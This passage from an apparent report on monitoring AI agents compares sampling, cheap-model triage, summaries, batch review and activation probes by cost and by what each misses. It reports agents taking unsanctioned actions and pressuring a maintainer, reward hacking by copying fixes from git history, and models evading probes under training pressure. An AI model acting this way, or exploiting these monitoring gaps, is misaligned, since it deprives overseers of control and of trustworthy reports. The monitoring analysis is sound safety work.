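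But a sample is a poor safeguard when a single session can do serious harm. In AISI's July incident, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A random sample of 12 runs would have had about a 66 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, which might have been enough to reveal the problem. It would have had about a 10 percent chance of including the run in which the agent pressured the project's maintainer. To stop such a run, a company has to monitor every run while the agents are working.

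A team could read more of the sessions where it expects problems, such as those in which agents had internet access or permission to change a live system. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a similar approach called LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. Targeted sampling finds more problems per dollar if the team has guessed correctly where they are. The rest of the budget should still go to random sessions, because only they can be relied on to include problems the team didn't expect.

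### Cheaper ways to read the sessions

Several methods can reduce the cost of reviewing the same 100,000 sessions. The table uses Opus 4.6 as the strong model and Haiku 4.5 as the cheap one, and leaves out human time. It assumes that tool outputs make up 80 percent of the text, that Haiku flags 5 percent of sessions, that each summary is 5,000 tokens long, and that the provider charges half price for requests that don't need an immediate answer.

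| Method | Cost ($) | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opus reads everything | 105,000 | Behavior that Opus considers normal |
| Opus reads everything at half price, with a delay | 52,500 | The same behavior, and the chance to stop a session |
| Opus reads a random 30 percent | 31,500 | Most individual cases |
| Haiku summarizes everything, Opus reads the summaries | 30,000 | Whatever Haiku leaves out |
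| Haiku reads everything, Opus reads what Haiku flags | 26,250 | Behavior that Haiku considers normal |
| Opus reads everything except tool outputs | 25,000 | Evidence that appears only in the outputs |

The last four options cost nearly the same, so a team should choose among them by what they miss. The random sample misses the most individual cases, but it is the only one whose misses don't depend on the session's content. Each of the other three can miss the same kind of behavior every time.

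Leaving out tool outputs saves money but can hide evidence the reviewer needs. The reviewer would still see that an agent edited a test file and ran `git show`, but not the official fix that the command printed, so it couldn't tell whether the agent copied the fix or had an honest reason to look at the history. It is safer to shorten only repetitive outputs, such as long installation logs, and keep the full text where a person or another reviewer can open it. Inspect Scout can also resume an interrupted scan, which avoids paying to review the same sessions twice after a crash.

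A cheap first pass lowers recall, because Opus never reviews the hacks that Haiku misses. The team can limit the loss by lowering the cutoff so that Haiku flags more sessions. If it flags 20 percent, the bill is $42,000, still well under half the cost of using Opus for every session. But a lower cutoff helps only if Haiku rates the behavior as at least slightly suspicious. Weaker models were good enough to write Hodoscope's short summaries of actions, but deciding that a whole session is harmless is harder.

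Text matching is an even cheaper first pass. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, it reduced the transcripts Claude had to read to about one in 52. But it would miss a new kind of incident that left none of the expected signs.

The team should measure recall for the whole series of checks, because any later check can discard a correct flag. As of early 2026, Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged simulated attacks but not how often those flags reached a person.

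Summaries save more when the team asks many questions. Haiku's reading and writing account for $22,500 of the $30,000, and the team pays that only once. Each further question to Opus about all 100,000 summaries costs about $7,500, compared with $105,000 for the full transcripts. But any detail left out of a summary is missing from every later search, so the team should regularly check some summaries against the full transcripts.

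Delayed batch processing is the safest way to save money on reviewing old transcripts, because the same model still reads the same text. It doesn't suit live agents, because a review that arrives the next day can help repair damage but can't prevent it. OpenAI's account in March described sending severe cases to people within 30 minutes.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that checks a model's activations instead of reading the transcript. Activations are large sets of numbers that the model produces as it works, and they represent what it is processing. The probe learns from labeled examples which patterns in those numbers accompany a certain behavior. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so checking them adds very little to the cost.

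There is good reason to use probes as a first filter. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both developed systems in which probes check the traffic and a language model examines what they flag. Those systems detect people misusing a model, for example for cyberattacks, not agents misbehaving on their own.

The evidence on misbehavior is also promising. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found that a simple probe was better than monitors that read a reasoning model's reasoning at predicting whether the model would give an unsafe answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it as the model works. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internals, so it has a commercial interest in the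 result.

A probe might detect a trick that nobody has described if its signal reflects something general, such as the model's recognition that it is taking a shortcut. If the signal reflects the particular tricks in the training examples, the probe is closer to a very fast scanner for those tricks. The probe would also probably miss behavior that the model does not represent as wrong.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes could do much better than simply asking a model, but only with enough training data, which doesn't exist for a behavior that nobody has noticed. Wong and colleagues found that probes, like AI judges, became less reliable when training penalized a model for triggering them. With probes, the model's internal activity changed.

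A team also needs access to the model's internals. The developer has that access, and so does anyone running a model with downloadable weights, but a customer who pays for an agent over the internet usually doesn't. Stored transcripts don't include activations, so checking old sessions would mean running the text through the model again.

### Dividing a fixed budget

For $31,500, the price of the 30 percent sample, a team without probes could instead have Haiku read all 100,000 sessions and Opus read the 5,000 that Haiku flags, plus 5,000 chosen at random from the rest. Haiku's review and Opus's reading of the flagged sessions would catch much of the behavior that is already familiar. Reading the random sessions costs only $5,250 and gives the team a way to discover what Haiku routinely overlooks.

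If the agents produce 100,000 sessions a month, a behavior that Haiku never flags and that occurs in one of 10,000 sessions has about a 39 percent chance of appearing in the random sample that Opus reviews in a given month. That chance rises to 95 percent over six months, but Opus or the person reading its report would still have to recognize the behavior.
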